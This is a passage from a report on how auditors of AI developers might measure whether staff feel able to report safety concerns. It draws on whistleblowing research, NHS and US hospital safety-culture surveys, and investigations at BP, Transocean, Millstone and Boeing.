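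Intentions may still be useful evidence to an auditor despite the correlation of 0.05. Bjørkelo and Bye argue that this figure probably underestimates the relationship between intending to report and reporting, because of the order in which researchers measured them. One of the two studies asked fast-food workers whether they would report a colleague who stole or gave away French fries, and whether they had reported one in the past year. It therefore compared present intentions with past actions, and found a correlation of 0.18. Someone who reported a colleague in March, suffered for it, and said in November that she would never do it again would count as having acted without intending to. A later study of bank employees found that those with experience of whistleblowing were somewhat less inclined to report in future, with a correlation of −0.20.

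The proper test would ask people whether they intend to report and then record who does. Bjørkelo and Bye searched the literature in 2012 and found no study that had done this. Intentions predict behaviour fairly well in many other areas. But a person answering a hypothetical question isn't worrying about her mortgage or facing a director, and her intentions may change when she is.

Oelrich later compared intention and action within one survey of 1,416 employees at companies with at least 100 staff. Those who had suspected serious fraud or corruption at their current company said whether they had reported it. The others imagined such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 ("very unlikely") to 5 ("very likely"). He scored an actual report as 5 and a failure to report as 1. The 233 people with a real case averaged 2.70, so about 42% of them had reported it. The 935 with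 an imaginary case averaged 3.35, which is about a 59% chance of reporting if 1 stands for 0% and 5 for 100%.

The gap of 17 percentage points is only a rough guide because the two groups are different people, and those who had come across fraud may have worked at worse companies. Still, a developer should expect fewer staff to report a danger than say they would.

Fear also seemed to matter more in real cases. Each additional point on Oelrich's fear scale went with a drop of 0.32 in the reporting score among people with a real case, but only 0.08 among those with an imaginary one. In one of his alternative analyses, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran had found something like the opposite, that threats of retaliation were related to intentions but not to actual reporting. Memory may explain part of the disagreement, since people who kept quiet about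 a real case have a reason to remember being afraid. Oelrich concludes that surveys of intentions can identify what encourages or discourages reporting, but not how strongly. An auditor could likewise use them to find obstacles to reporting rather than to forecast how many people will come forward.

### Rewriting a general item

The best way to address these problems is to write questions specifically for this purpose that name a risk, a reporting channel and a fixed period. The US Merit Systems Protection Board has surveyed federal employees in roughly this way since the 1980s. According to Bjørkelo and Bye, respondents first say whether they personally observed, or had direct evidence of, any of 18 types of wrongdoing in the past 12 months. They then pick the most serious case and say whether they reported it. Asking people only whether they are whistleblowers would not separate those who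 saw nothing from those who kept quiet, because both groups would answer "no".

One of Edmondson's items, "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues", shows what has to change. An engineer could agree with it while thinking of late deliveries or a rude colleague. It is about members in general rather than about her, and about the team rather than anyone with the power to stop a launch. It also has no time limit, so she may be thinking of a manager who left two years ago. For an audit of an AI developer, four questions could replace it:

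1. In the past 12 months, did you personally see evidence that the company was about to release a model that had failed or skipped a required safety test?
2. If so, think of the most serious case. Whom did you tell? (Nobody, a teammate, my manager, the safety officer, the anonymous hotline, a board member, someone else.)
3. Suppose you saw such evidence next week and your director wanted to release the model anyway. How likely is it that you would report it to the safety officer within two days?
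4. If you did report it, how likely is it that the company would delay the release until someone had checked?

The first two questions are about conduct and should carry the most weight. The list of recipients matters because it distinguishes telling a teammate over lunch from telling someone who can act. The third question measures willingness and includes the director's opposition, which the original item leaves out. It also asks what the respondent herself would do. Some published questionnaires ask whether people would feel obliged to report, or what an imaginary third person would do, which isn't quite what an auditor needs. The fourth measures perceived impact, and is included because a 2012 study by Miceli and colleagues found that people's sense of leverage in the situation predicted actual whistleblowing better than a proactive personality did.

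Suppose 400 people respond, 24 of them saw a failed or missing test, and 15 of the 24 told the safety officer, the hotline or a board member. The reporting rate is 15/24, or about 63%. This is an imprecise guide to what the next person would do, since a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 79%. But the nine people who did not use a formal route are still a finding in themselves, whatever the average score for psychological safety.

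Purpose-written questions have no history of use, so nobody knows what a normal result is, and the auditor can compare the company only with others that use the same wording. People may also disagree about what counts as a required test. The company can reduce this problem by trying the questions on ten or so employees from different departments and asking what they think each one means. After that, it should keep the wording the same from year to year. The company can also run Edmondson's scale alongside the new questions, as long as the auditor reports that scale's result as psychological safety within teams.

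Overstated intentions are harder to fix, but an experiment within the survey can help. The company gives a random half of the staff the third question as it stands and the other half a version without the director's opposition. If 170 of 200 people (85%) say they would probably report the failed test when the director has no view, but only 110 of 200 (55%) say so when the director wants to go ahead, the director's opposition lowers stated willingness to report by 30 percentage points. Both groups may overstate their willingness, but if they do so about equally, the overstatement largely cancels out when the company compares them. If Oelrich is right that people underestimate the effect of fear in imagined cases, the drop in a real case would be larger than 30 points.

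## What have hospital staff surveys shown?

Hospitals have asked staff about raising concerns for many years, so they have a record of past results that newly written questions lack. The National Health Service (NHS) in England has run one of the world's largest workforce surveys every year since 2003. NHS Staff Survey (2026), the briefing on the latest national results, covers autumn 2025. All 206 NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and community services, had to take part, and 751,088 of their employees responded, or 49% of those eligible.

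Each trust invites everyone who is on its payroll on September 1, from surgeons to clerks, to take the main survey. According to the NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *NHS Staff Survey 2025*, a guide to the results, people who work only as temporary "bank" staff get a separate questionnaire. Cleaners who work for outside contractors and nurses who resigned in August do not receive the main survey.

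Four of the statements are about raising concerns. The first two deal with unsafe clinical practice and the other two with anything that worries the respondent. The published figures add together everyone who agrees or strongly agrees:

| Statement | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 75.2% | 72.1% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 71.1% |
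| I am confident that my organisation would address that concern | 59.5% | 56.8% | 56.9% | 56.8% | 55.5% |
| I feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns me | 62.1% | 61.5% | 62.4% | 61.8% | 60.3% |
| If I did, I am confident that my organisation would address it | 49.8% | 48.7% | 50.1% | 49.5% | 47.6% |

In 2025, all four were at their lowest for five years. But HSJ, a trade magazine for the health service, reported that the figure for feeling secure was nearly five points higher in 2021 than in 2017. Most of that gain has since gone, so over eight years that figure looks more like a rise and a fall than a steady decline.

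Some of the 28.9% outside the 71.1% will have neither agreed nor disagreed, so the figure also doesn't show that all of them are afraid. The charity Patient Safety Learning allows for this by writing that more than 200,000 respondents could not say that they would feel secure. An auditor should ask for the full breakdown of answers, since a company where 29% are undecided has a different problem from one where 29% strongly disagree.

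Average scores are even easier to misread. The National Guardian's Office, which supported the "guardians" whom staff in each NHS trust can approach with a concern, analysed the 2022 results in *Fear and futility* (2023). The average score for raising concerns, on a scale from 0 to 10, had fallen from 6.5 to 6.4. The office called this a 1.5% change and took it to mean that more than 9,000 of the roughly 600,000 respondents had a worse perception. But the average cannot show how many people changed their minds, because a fall of 0.1 could come from 60,000 people each scoring one point lower or from 6,000 people dropping from 10 to 0.

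### Feeling safe and expecting action

In 2025, the share of staff who would feel secure raising a clinical concern was 15.6 percentage points higher than the share who were confident their trust would address it. For concerns of any kind, the gap was 12.7 points. The shares who feel safe and who expect action have fallen by similar amounts since 2021, so both gaps are within half a point of their size that year.

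The published figures don't show how many respondents feel secure raising concerns but aren't confident that the trust would act on them. For clinical concerns, the share is at least 15.6%, and could be as high as 44.5% if everyone who lacks confidence in the trust still feels secure. An auditor with the raw responses could count these people. The number matters because a stronger promise of protection would do little for them.

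Staff also distinguish between their manager and their organisation. In the same survey, 71.3% said their immediate manager cared about their concerns. Scores on three of the four questions about how managers listen and help were at five-year highs, while scores on all four questions about raising concerns were at five-year lows. A trust that had asked only about immediate managers would have missed the decline. This is good evidence for treating team psychological safety as separate from speak-up climate, although a national average cannot show that the two differ in any particular hospital.

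The questions about errors show a similar pattern. About a third of staff (33.7%) had seen an error, near miss or incident in the past month that could have hurt someone. 86.2% said their organisation encourages staff to report such events, 67.3% that it acts to stop them happening again, 61.0% that it gives staff feedback on changes, and 59.3% that it treats the people involved fairly. Encouragement is the easiest of these for an employer to provide, and it scored by far the highest. An AI developer that asked staff only whether it encourages reports would probably also get a flattering result.

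### Two questionnaires that hospitals share

In the United States, the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes a questionnaire that any hospital can use. The first version, from 2004, had 42 questions in 12 groups. According to AHRQ, Version 2.0, from 2019, has 32 questions in 10 groups, plus two stand-alone questions and six about the respondent's background. AHRQ's *Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, Version 2.0 User's Guide* (2019) explains how to run the survey, analyse the data and report the results.

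One group of questions, "communication openness", asks how often staff in the unit speak up about something that may harm patient care, and whether they do so when the person acting unsafely has more authority. It also asks whether those with authority are open to such concerns, and whether staff are afraid to ask questions when something seems wrong. The question about authority is close to the case of the engineer and her director but, like Edmondson's item about problems and tough issues, it asks about staff in general rather than the respondent. A separate question about conduct asks how many safety events the respondent has reported in the past year.

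The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire is an older alternative that researchers use in many countries. Its teamwork scale includes the statement that it is difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care. Its safety scale covers whether colleagues encourage respondents to report concerns and whether they know the proper channels.

The usual scoring methods can give different results for the same answers. AHRQ calculates the percentage of favourable answers to each question and averages those percentages across a group of questions. Pfeiffer, Atkinson and colleagues (2023), who studied whether safety climate survey results among operating room staff were associated with surgical infections, used a common method for the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire. It counts a person as positive if their average across a scale is at least 4 out of 5. Suppose everyone in a hospital answers four questions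 with 4, 4, 4 and 2. Three of the four answers are favourable, so AHRQ's method gives 75%. Each person's average is 3.5, so the other method gives 0%.

Either method can hide the answer an auditor cares about most. On the six-statement teamwork scale, a nurse might give the best answer to five statements and the worst answer to the one about difficulty speaking up. Her average is 26/6, or 4.3, so she counts as positive.

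US hospitals can submit their survey data to AHRQ's database and, according to AHRQ's *Participating in the SOPS® Hospital Survey Database*, receive a report comparing their results with those of other participants. The 2024 edition, Tyler, Yalden and Fan's *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0*, has data from 445 hospitals. AHRQ's *2021 SOPS Hospital 2.0 Database Report* (2021) gives percentiles, so a hospital can see, for example, that it scores higher than 60% of the others. However, hospitals choose whether to submit, and those with embarrassing results have less reason to. AHRQ's *The SOPS® Databases Submission System* notes that each report includes a section on how representative its data are.

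The NHS makes its comparisons between trusts fairer in two ways. It compares trusts only with others of the same type, since results differ a lot between types. In 2025, 69.8% of staff at community trusts felt safe to speak up about anything, against 54.5% at ambulance trusts. The NHS also adjusts for the mix of occupations, because managers tend to answer some questions more favourably. Suppose 80% of managers and 60% of other staff feel safe. If managers are 20% of respondents at one trust but 5% at a typical trust, the first trust's raw figure is 64% and its adjusted figure is 61%. The adjusted figure is better for comparing trusts, but it is no longer the share of the trust's respondents who said they felt safe, and neither figure shows the 20-point gap between managers and other staff.

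### Do hospitals with better scores harm fewer patients?

*The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (Vikan, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 34 studies that compared staff surveys with harm to patients. Of these, 26 (76%) reported less harm where survey scores were better.

A count of studies doesn't show how strong the relationship is, and seven of the 34 studies measured harm by asking nurses to recall or estimate how often things had gone wrong. A nurse who is unhappy with her hospital may give it poor marks for safety and also remember more mistakes. Many of the studies also made a lot of comparisons. If a researcher compares 12 groups of questions with eight kinds of harm, about five of the 96 results will pass the usual 5% test by chance alone. One study of 37 US hospital units found fewer falls where staff rated teamwork highly, but more falls where they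 rated management support highly.

Mardon and colleagues' 2010 study is probably the most relevant in the review for an auditor interested in whether staff speak up. It compared answers from 56,480 staff at 179 US hospitals with a combined measure of eight complications recorded in hospital data. Most parts of AHRQ's questionnaire, including teamwork and management support, were moderately related to fewer complications, but communication openness and the number of events staff had reported were not.

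The evidence on deaths is mixed. A 2017 study by Olds and colleagues, *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, covered 27,009 nurses and 852,974 patients at 600 US hospitals. It reported an odds ratio of 0.92, meaning that better safety scores went with 8% lower odds of dying. For a death rate of 20 in every 1,000 patients, that is a drop to about 18. But the safety score no longer predicted deaths once Olds and colleagues accounted for nurses' working environment. A hospital that treats its nurses well may have both better scores and fewer deaths without one causing the other. Shahian and colleagues found no significant relationship between safety scores and deaths within 30 days at 171 hospitals, and Davenport and colleagues found none with deaths at 52.

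*How does staff and patient feedback on hospital quality relate to mortality outcomes?* (Borrelli, Birch and Spencer, 2023) followed 128 English hospital trusts over three years. It compared the share of staff who would recommend their trust's care with the ratio of actual to expected deaths. Where ten percentage points more staff recommended the care, the ratio was about 0.003 lower, or three fewer deaths for every 1,000 expected. The result was statistically significant, but the whole analysis explained only about 4% of the variation between results. (The paper prints a confidence interval from −0.579 to −0.004 around an estimate of −0.031, but the lower limit is probably a misprint for −0.058.) Recommending a hospital to a friend is also quite different from being willing to report a colleague.

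Studies of infections show how much sample size matters. In a 2016 paper, Fan and colleagues compared staff surveys from seven US hospitals with infections after colon surgery and found a correlation of −0.85 between communication openness and infections. With only seven hospitals, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.98 to −0.26, and the relationship was no longer significant after they adjusted for patients' health and the volume of surgery. Pfeiffer and colleagues later surveyed 2,769 operating-room staff at 54 Swiss hospitals and looked at three kinds of surgery. Infections tended to be less common where scores were higher, but the only significant result was for the safety scale in hip and knee operations. The teamwork scale, which contains the statement about speaking up, was not significantly related to infections in any of the three kinds of surgery.

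It isn't clear whether more or fewer recorded incidents is better. A 2012 study by Camargo and colleagues used a survey of 3,562 staff in 62 US emergency and acute-care units. Better survey scores were unrelated to preventable harm but were associated with 1.79 times as many near misses caught in time (95% interval 1.06 to 3.03). Staff who feel able to speak up may catch more errors or simply record more of them. Pfeiffer and colleagues had a similar concern about infections, because hospitals that look more thoroughly can find more infections.

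*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety* compared NHS trusts' incident-reporting rates with their staff survey results. Trusts where staff felt encouraged to report had higher reporting rates (correlation 0.26). The correlations for feedback on changes (0.20) and confidentiality (0.17) were lower. All three are weak, but they are more relevant to an auditor than data on deaths or infections because they connect staff views of reporting with how much reporting happens. The study found no significant relationship between reporting rates and deaths.

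### From many hospitals to one

Even a real correlation of 0.26 is of little help in judging a single hospital. Among 100 hospitals, 50 will be above the median for staff who feel encouraged to report. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, about 29 of those 50 will also be above the median for actual reporting. Someone who called all 50 "good at reporting" based on the survey would be wrong in about 21 cases, compared with about 25 if they had tossed a coin for each hospital.

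A single hospital's score may also be imprecise. In the Swiss analysis of hip and knee surgery, the median hospital had 17 respondents, so one person's answer could move its score by about six percentage points. If those 17 people are treated as a random sample, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points either way. Random errors can average out across dozens of hospitals, but an auditor reporting on only one can't rely on that.

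A correlation between survey scores and patient harm also does not show what causes what. Staff may feel less safe because they have watched patients come to harm. *The friends and family test*, a study of why NHS staff would or would not recommend their employer, points out that the direction of causation is hard to establish. An auditor should therefore not advise a hospital or a company that raising its score will reduce accidents.

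### How regulators use the results

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, uses the NHS survey mainly to help decide what to inspect. NHS England's *NHS Staff Survey in England* describes the results as one of the things that help CQC choose whom, where and what to inspect. Under a system called Intelligent Monitoring, CQC (2014) combined more than 150 indicators, including some from the staff survey, and put most hospital trusts into one of six priority bands for inspection.

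*Intelligent Monitoring* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the system could predict the quality of care in those trusts. *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*, an account of this King's College London work by UKRI, Britain's public research funder, reports that the system could not accurately predict what inspectors found on site. The test covered all the indicators together, so the staff survey alone might have predicted better or worse. Still, the regulator could not reliably identify poor hospitals remotely with over 150 indicators and hundreds of thousands of survey responses, so an auditor with only one survey should not expect to do better.

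The results can also serve as supporting evidence. According to the Coordination Centre's guide, CQC uses them to monitor whether trusts continue to meet essential standards. A low score for raising concerns would strengthen similar evidence from complaints or interviews.

Accreditation bodies can require hospitals to survey their staff. During the 2010s the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, expected hospital leaders to evaluate safety culture regularly with a valid and reliable tool. An inspector could check this without deciding what score was good enough. This avoids the worst incentive, which is for managers to press staff for better answers, but a hospital could meet the requirement every year while its results got worse.

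The National Guardian's Office built an index from four NHS survey questions to rank trusts on their speak-up culture. NHS Providers' *On the Day Briefing* explains that the index was meant to let trusts compare themselves at a glance and help struggling trusts pair up with higher scorers. The Office stopped producing the index after the 2021 edition. Its *FTSU Index 2021* announced that the Office would consider the questions as part of a broader view of speaking up.

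### The regulator's own staff

CQC has also had to investigate how it handles concerns, including those of its own employees. *Listening, learning, responding to concerns* reports that the share of CQC employees who thought it was safe to challenge the way things were done fell from 49% in 2021 to 29% in the latest staff survey. The review's findings agreed with the survey, as staff who gave it feedback also lacked confidence in speaking up.

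The review found problems that the survey could not have identified. Two of CQC's three guardians had left without being replaced, and the remaining one had lost administrative support. The board member responsible for speaking up had also left. In 2022, the board had rejected a revised policy that departed significantly from national guidance.

This is a useful example of a survey agreeing with a review, but it isn't an independent test, because the review used the survey as part of its evidence. The 20-point fall was also an unusually obvious warning, since most yearly changes in the NHS results are between zero and two points.

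Such warnings help only if someone acts on them. According to *The friends and family test*, Sir Robert Francis's inquiries into poor care at Mid Staffordshire, an NHS trust, found that staff concerns about the emergency department had been a warning sign that nobody heeded.

### What an AI developer could borrow

An AI developer could use the NHS questions with little rewriting. It could ask whether staff would feel secure raising concerns about an unsafe model release, and whether they are confident the company would address the concern. Asking both matters more than the exact wording, because the NHS results show that well over half of staff can feel secure while far fewer expect action. The developer could also copy the separate questions on encouragement, fair treatment, action and feedback.

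The NHS percentages are a poor benchmark for AI developers. Doctors and nurses have professional duties to raise concerns about patients, which most AI engineers don't have, and many have spent years in organisations that count and discuss errors. If 75% of a developer's staff felt secure raising concerns, exceeding the NHS figure of 71% would mean little.

Small samples are another difficulty. The average NHS trust had about 3,600 respondents in 2025. At a developer with 400 respondents, a fall of two percentage points represents eight people and could easily reflect who joined and left during the year. An auditor would need to see a larger change, or the same change several years running, before giving it much weight.

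There are also too few AI developers to repeat the hospital research. The experts who drafted the EU's code expected it to cover perhaps 5 to 15 companies. With ten companies, a correlation between survey scores and some measure of safety would have to be above about 0.63 to pass the usual 5% test, whereas with 128 hospitals about 0.17 is enough. Most of the relationships found in hospitals would be too weak to detect in a group of ten. Developers also differ in size and in what they build, so it would be hard to group them for fair comparison.

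Finally, hospitals can count deaths and infections every month, but the harms that worry people most about advanced AI may be rare, may happen outside the company, or may not have happened yet. A developer with a terrible speak-up climate could therefore have a clean record for years. An auditor could count events in the developer's own work, such as required tests that teams skipped, faults that staff caught before release, and faults that users found afterwards. If a developer's survey results improve and staff start catching more faults before release, the higher count may be good news, as it may have been in the emergency units. The auditor would have to look at individual cases to find out whether staff were catching a larger share of the faults or the models had more of them.

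## What happened when investigators and regulators elsewhere relied on staff surveys?

The people who examined BP's US refineries, Transocean's oil rigs, the Millstone nuclear plant and Boeing each had one company to judge, as an auditor of an AI developer does. They all asked staff about raising concerns, and none relied on a questionnaire alone.

### A questionnaire for five refineries

After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to set up an independent panel on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical leaks rather than slips and falls. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, could not find a suitable questionnaire, so it wrote its own, with 65 statements, and hired a survey firm to run it.

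Over two weeks in May 2006, 7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors (72%) responded. The firm sent teams to each refinery to explain how the survey protected anonymity and how it differed from BP's earlier ones. The teams also showed a video of the workers' union president alongside Baker. Most respondents (61%) used paper forms.

The panel treated the answers as perceptions rather than facts, partly because some respondents might have lacked first-hand knowledge. It therefore concentrated on contractors and on groups such as operators and maintenance technicians, whose jobs probably put them close to the hazards. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be to look separately at the answers of people who train, test and release models.

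The panel also accepted that 60% favourable answers might be good in an ordinary staff survey, but not in one about catastrophic accidents. It generally counted a result as positive if more than 80% of answers were favourable and less than 20% were unfavourable, and it wanted BP's managers to pay particular attention to anything above 25% unfavourable. People could also answer "?" if they did not know or had no opinion. If 70% of operators agreed that they could report a near miss safely, 12% disagreed and 18% chose "?", the result would meet the threshold for unfavourable answers but not the one for favourable answers. The panel admitted that no definitive guidance supported any particular cut-off. The EU's code for AI developers does not give even a rough one.

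Nobody else had taken the survey, so the panel could not tell whether BP was better or worse than other refiners, or whether it was improving. Publishing the questionnaire could have solved this problem for later users. But *Impact of BP Baker Report* (Rodriguez, 2011) reports a survey of 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list, conducted two years after the panel's report, which indicated that few organisations had used the questionnaire. Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, avoided this problem by giving staff at many banks and insurers the same risk culture survey, so that it could compare each company with its peers.

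The panel also interviewed more than 700 BP employees. The Independent quotes its finding that a significant number of hourly workers said incidents, near misses and safety concerns sometimes went unreported. Some blamed fear of repercussions, and others thought the refinery would not act. The ratings could not have given the panel these reasons.

The panel's technical consultants found a problem that a survey would probably have missed. On one tower at the Whiting refinery, pressure had built up between safety devices where there should have been little. Each quarterly log for the previous two years had recorded it, but nobody fixed it until the consultants raised it.

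### Two true statements about one oil rig

Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, hired Lloyd's Register to examine safety culture on four rigs and at its Houston headquarters. According to Energy Voice, it did so after a series of serious accidents and near misses. The law firm Parker Waichman LLP, summarising New York Times reporting, says two inspectors visited the Deepwater Horizon from March 12 to 16, 2010, and held focus groups and interviews with at least 40 Transocean workers. The rig exploded on April 20, killing 11 people. The findings were confidential until journalists obtained them in July.

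The best-known result, reported for CNN in *Study* (Chernoff, 2010), is that only 46.3% of participants felt they could report a risky situation without fear of reprisal if their own actions had caused it, for example by damaging equipment. But Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010) quotes another passage, in which almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action if the matter was "within the immediate control of the rig".

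These results are compatible. A worker might readily report a loose handrail, keep quiet about a tool he had dropped, and see no point in objecting to a maintenance schedule that someone in Houston controlled. Harper's *Spotty Record on Oil Rig Safety* (2010) quotes the Times on workers who believed that equipment was unreliable because drilling took priority over planned maintenance. An auditor who saw only one result would misjudge the rig.

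Energy Voice reports that about 54% of workers on the Deepwater Horizon feared reprisals, against 43% across the four rigs. The 54% may be everyone outside the 46.3%, in which case it could include people who were undecided. The gap between this rig and the average could also be chance, because the sample was small. A result of 46.3% would fit 19 people out of 41, and if those 41 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way.

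Even so, British safety inspectors found signs of the same fear when they separately examined four Transocean rigs in the North Sea. SHP Online's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs* reports that they praised the company's training and communication but warned that a culture of discipline and blame could compromise safety. Neither review shows that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon kept quiet about the well that blew out.

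### "100 percent" at Millstone

By 1996, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had dealt for years with staff complaints at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, many of them about retaliation. All three reactors were shut down. In its *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), the NRC told the operator, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, to fix its handling of employees' concerns and hire an independent organisation to oversee the work before restarting any reactor.

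The company hired Little Harbor Consultants, which mainly used structured interviews with a fixed set of questions. Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, reports that the consultants interviewed 239 people in the summer of 1997 and 298 the following February, with a cross-section from every work group and department. They asked whether people were willing to raise concerns and whether they trusted the company to handle them properly.

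In August 1997, the consultants told the commissioners that 100% of those interviewed were willing to raise safety concerns. David Lochbaum, an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, objected that this implied people felt free to raise concerns with the company. Travers (1997), who ran the NRC office responsible for Millstone, replied that the figure did include employees who might go to the NRC instead. The result would still have been 100% if only 200 of the 239 interviewees (84%) would have told the company and the other 39 would have told only the NRC. The consultants then looked for ways to distinguish between these options in later interviews.

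Travers also agreed with Lochbaum that the NRC should weigh the complaints it received. Callan's figures show why they were useful:

| Period | Concerns raised with the company | Allegations made to the NRC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 96 | 71 | 1.4 |
| 1997 | 199 | 74 | 2.7 |
| January and February 1998 | 47 | 10 | 4.7 |

The 74 allegations in 1997 were the most for any US nuclear site, but staff were also taking a growing share of their concerns to the company, which the NRC read as a sign that they were willing to use the company's internal programme. The company substantiated about 55% of the concerns it received in both 1996 and 1997, so the increase was probably not just trivial complaints. However, the company judged those cases itself. It had also expanded the programme's staff from three or four people to about 25, which may have attracted more reports whether or not people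 felt safer.

NRC evaluators therefore checked the programme directly by reading 18 case files. They found that, with minor exceptions, the programme protected people's identities, resolved cases on time and reached conclusions that the evidence supported. In one case, it had closed a concern too early. The consultants also asked people who had used the programme whether they would use it again, and 88% said yes.

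In the same summer as the 100% figure, the company disciplined two contractors but later decided this was inappropriate and reversed it. Little Harbor investigated whether the discipline amounted to harassment or intimidation. In response to this and a similar dispute, the company set up a board to review serious disciplinary action before it took effect, partly to check that the action would not make others afraid to raise concerns.

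### Boeing's surveys, its unions' surveys and 250 interviews

Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety management in 2020, after two fatal crashes. The review panel analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two of its unions, read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and interviewed over 250 people at Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024. The interviews lasted at least an hour each, and the interviewees ranged from line workers to a member of Boeing's board.

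The panel sorted survey answers into positive and negative and paid most attention to what people wrote or seemed to mean. Its description of this method does not include the number of respondents. Confidentiality agreements also kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the report. Outsiders therefore cannot check how well the surveys support the panel's conclusions.

The interviews gave the clearest evidence about reporting. Boeing launched an online portal called Speak Up in 2019, and its policy named the portal as a preferred way to report. Employees told the panel that they did not trust the portal's anonymity and would rather go to their managers. The panel could not verify that managers recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. Some managers might also have to investigate reports from within their own chain of command while deciding pay and promotions, which made some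 employees hesitate to report.

More than 1,000 people at Boeing carry out safety checks on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had moved them into a separate structure to protect their independence, but the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the order of furloughs. An AI developer's own safety testers could face a similar risk.

Employees may have been more careful about what they said in the interviews, though. Some mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and some panel members thought employees treated the conversation as an audit. An auditor who uses interviews to check a survey should ask who prepared the interviewees and what they were told.

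### Who commissioned the work

Transocean commissioned its review and kept the results to itself. BP also paid for the Baker Panel, as Chemical Safety Board chair Carolyn Merritt acknowledged on the board's behalf in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*. But the panel wrote and published its own report, and BP could comment only on its factual accuracy. A review paid for by a company can therefore still be critical if the company does not control what is published.

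Millstone's operator also chose and paid its own overseer, Little Harbor, subject to the NRC's approval. NRC staff interviewed each member of the team by telephone, and both companies had to certify under oath that the team was financially independent. The contract barred Little Harbor from working for the operator's parent group for 12 months after the NRC's order ended, so that the hope of more work would not give the consultants a reason to write favorable reports.

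The operator later wanted to change the contract so that it could keep using the consultants. In *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, Travers (1999) did not object, because the consultants had been properly critical and local people trusted them. This was reasonable because the consultants had already finished most of their work. But a ban on further work does little to keep consultants independent if they expect the company to lift it at the end.

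At Boeing, the panel had both union and company surveys. A union may want to show that management ignores its members, while a company may want to show progress, so agreement between their surveys is stronger evidence than either result alone. At most AI developers, union surveys would miss most staff because few belong to a union, and even at Boeing they would not have covered everyone.

### One refinery, one rig, one work group

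Of the 7,451 survey responses, 3,467 came from BP's Texas City refinery and only 531 from Toledo. If 40% of respondents at Toledo had been afraid to report and only 10% elsewhere, the figure for all the refineries would have been about 12%, below the panel's 20% mark. The panel avoided hiding such differences by comparing refineries and job groups, although it promised not to report on any group of fewer than 15 people.

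The panel's conclusions about trust and open communication also varied by refinery. EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007) reports that the panel found a positive and trusting environment at Cherry Point but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. BP's management, by contrast, had received combined data from its refineries. A Department of Energy safety advisory (2007) warned the department's own facilities that combining the data this way had removed details of individual sites before they reached top management.

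Boeing staff who carried out checks for the FAA felt less supported at sites away from Renton and Everett, the main factories in Washington state. The panel recommended that Boeing measure awareness of its safety culture work, paying particular attention to differences between sites.

Millstone's managers kept a list of work groups, called "focus areas", where people might not feel free to speak up. The list shrank from 33 in mid-1997 to nine by March 1998. NRC staff noticed that no new areas had been added, even though the company was still stepping in to deal with problems. The company explained that it no longer listed problems it caught early. The NRC accepted the policy but warned that the count might no longer be a useful indicator. An auditor who is given a falling count of problem teams should first ask whether the criteria for listing them have changed.

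### Did anyone have to act?

The NRC's 1996 review of Millstone found problems that earlier reports had already identified. The operator's own task group reported a lack of trust between employees and managers in 1991, a contractor warned about the culture in 1995, and another internal assessment found many of the same problems in January 1996. Managers had all three reports but did not carry out the recommendations effectively. The earlier surveys and reviews failed because managers faced no consequences for ignoring the findings, not because the questions were poor.

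After the order, the company could not restart a reactor until it satisfied the NRC. Little Harbor made about 111 recommendations, and by April 1998 the company had responded to all but four. The consultants fully accepted 43 of the responses, accepted 24 but wanted to keep monitoring, and still had to evaluate 40. NRC inspectors criticised the consultants for not formally tracking the responses until that year. Managers whose own staff rated them poorly in the company's leadership surveys had to work on improvement plans. The commissioners authorised the first restart in June 1998, but the outside oversight continued. Travers recommended ending it the following January, after seven more months of good results, and one commissioner agreed in *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010* (1999).

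BP and Boeing faced weaker pressure, since neither had to stop operating until its staff felt safer. The Baker Panel recommended that BP hire an independent monitor to report to its board every year for five years, and BP said it would adopt the panel's recommendations, according to Convenience Store News. Boeing's panel gave the company six months to produce an action plan with milestones. In its September 2024 update, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations and said it was tracking each one. Transocean had only five weeks between the inspectors' visit and the explosion, hardly long enough to change a culture but possibly long enough to ask the crew which problems they were afraid to report.

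An AI developer's survey will usually resemble Millstone's reports from before 1996 more than its later ones. The company may have good intentions but no deadline for fixing the problems the survey finds. An auditor can at least ask for the results of the last three surveys and check whether the same problem appears in all of them.

### What official guidance now asks for

The NRC still uses more than surveys to judge a troubled plant's culture. Under its inspection manual, two different assessors observe selected work within a department. They also obtain investigations into the failures that led to the inspection, and any company or outside assessments of safety culture from the past five years. Those assessments might include a company's survey. Canada's pipeline guidance similarly calls for at least three methods.

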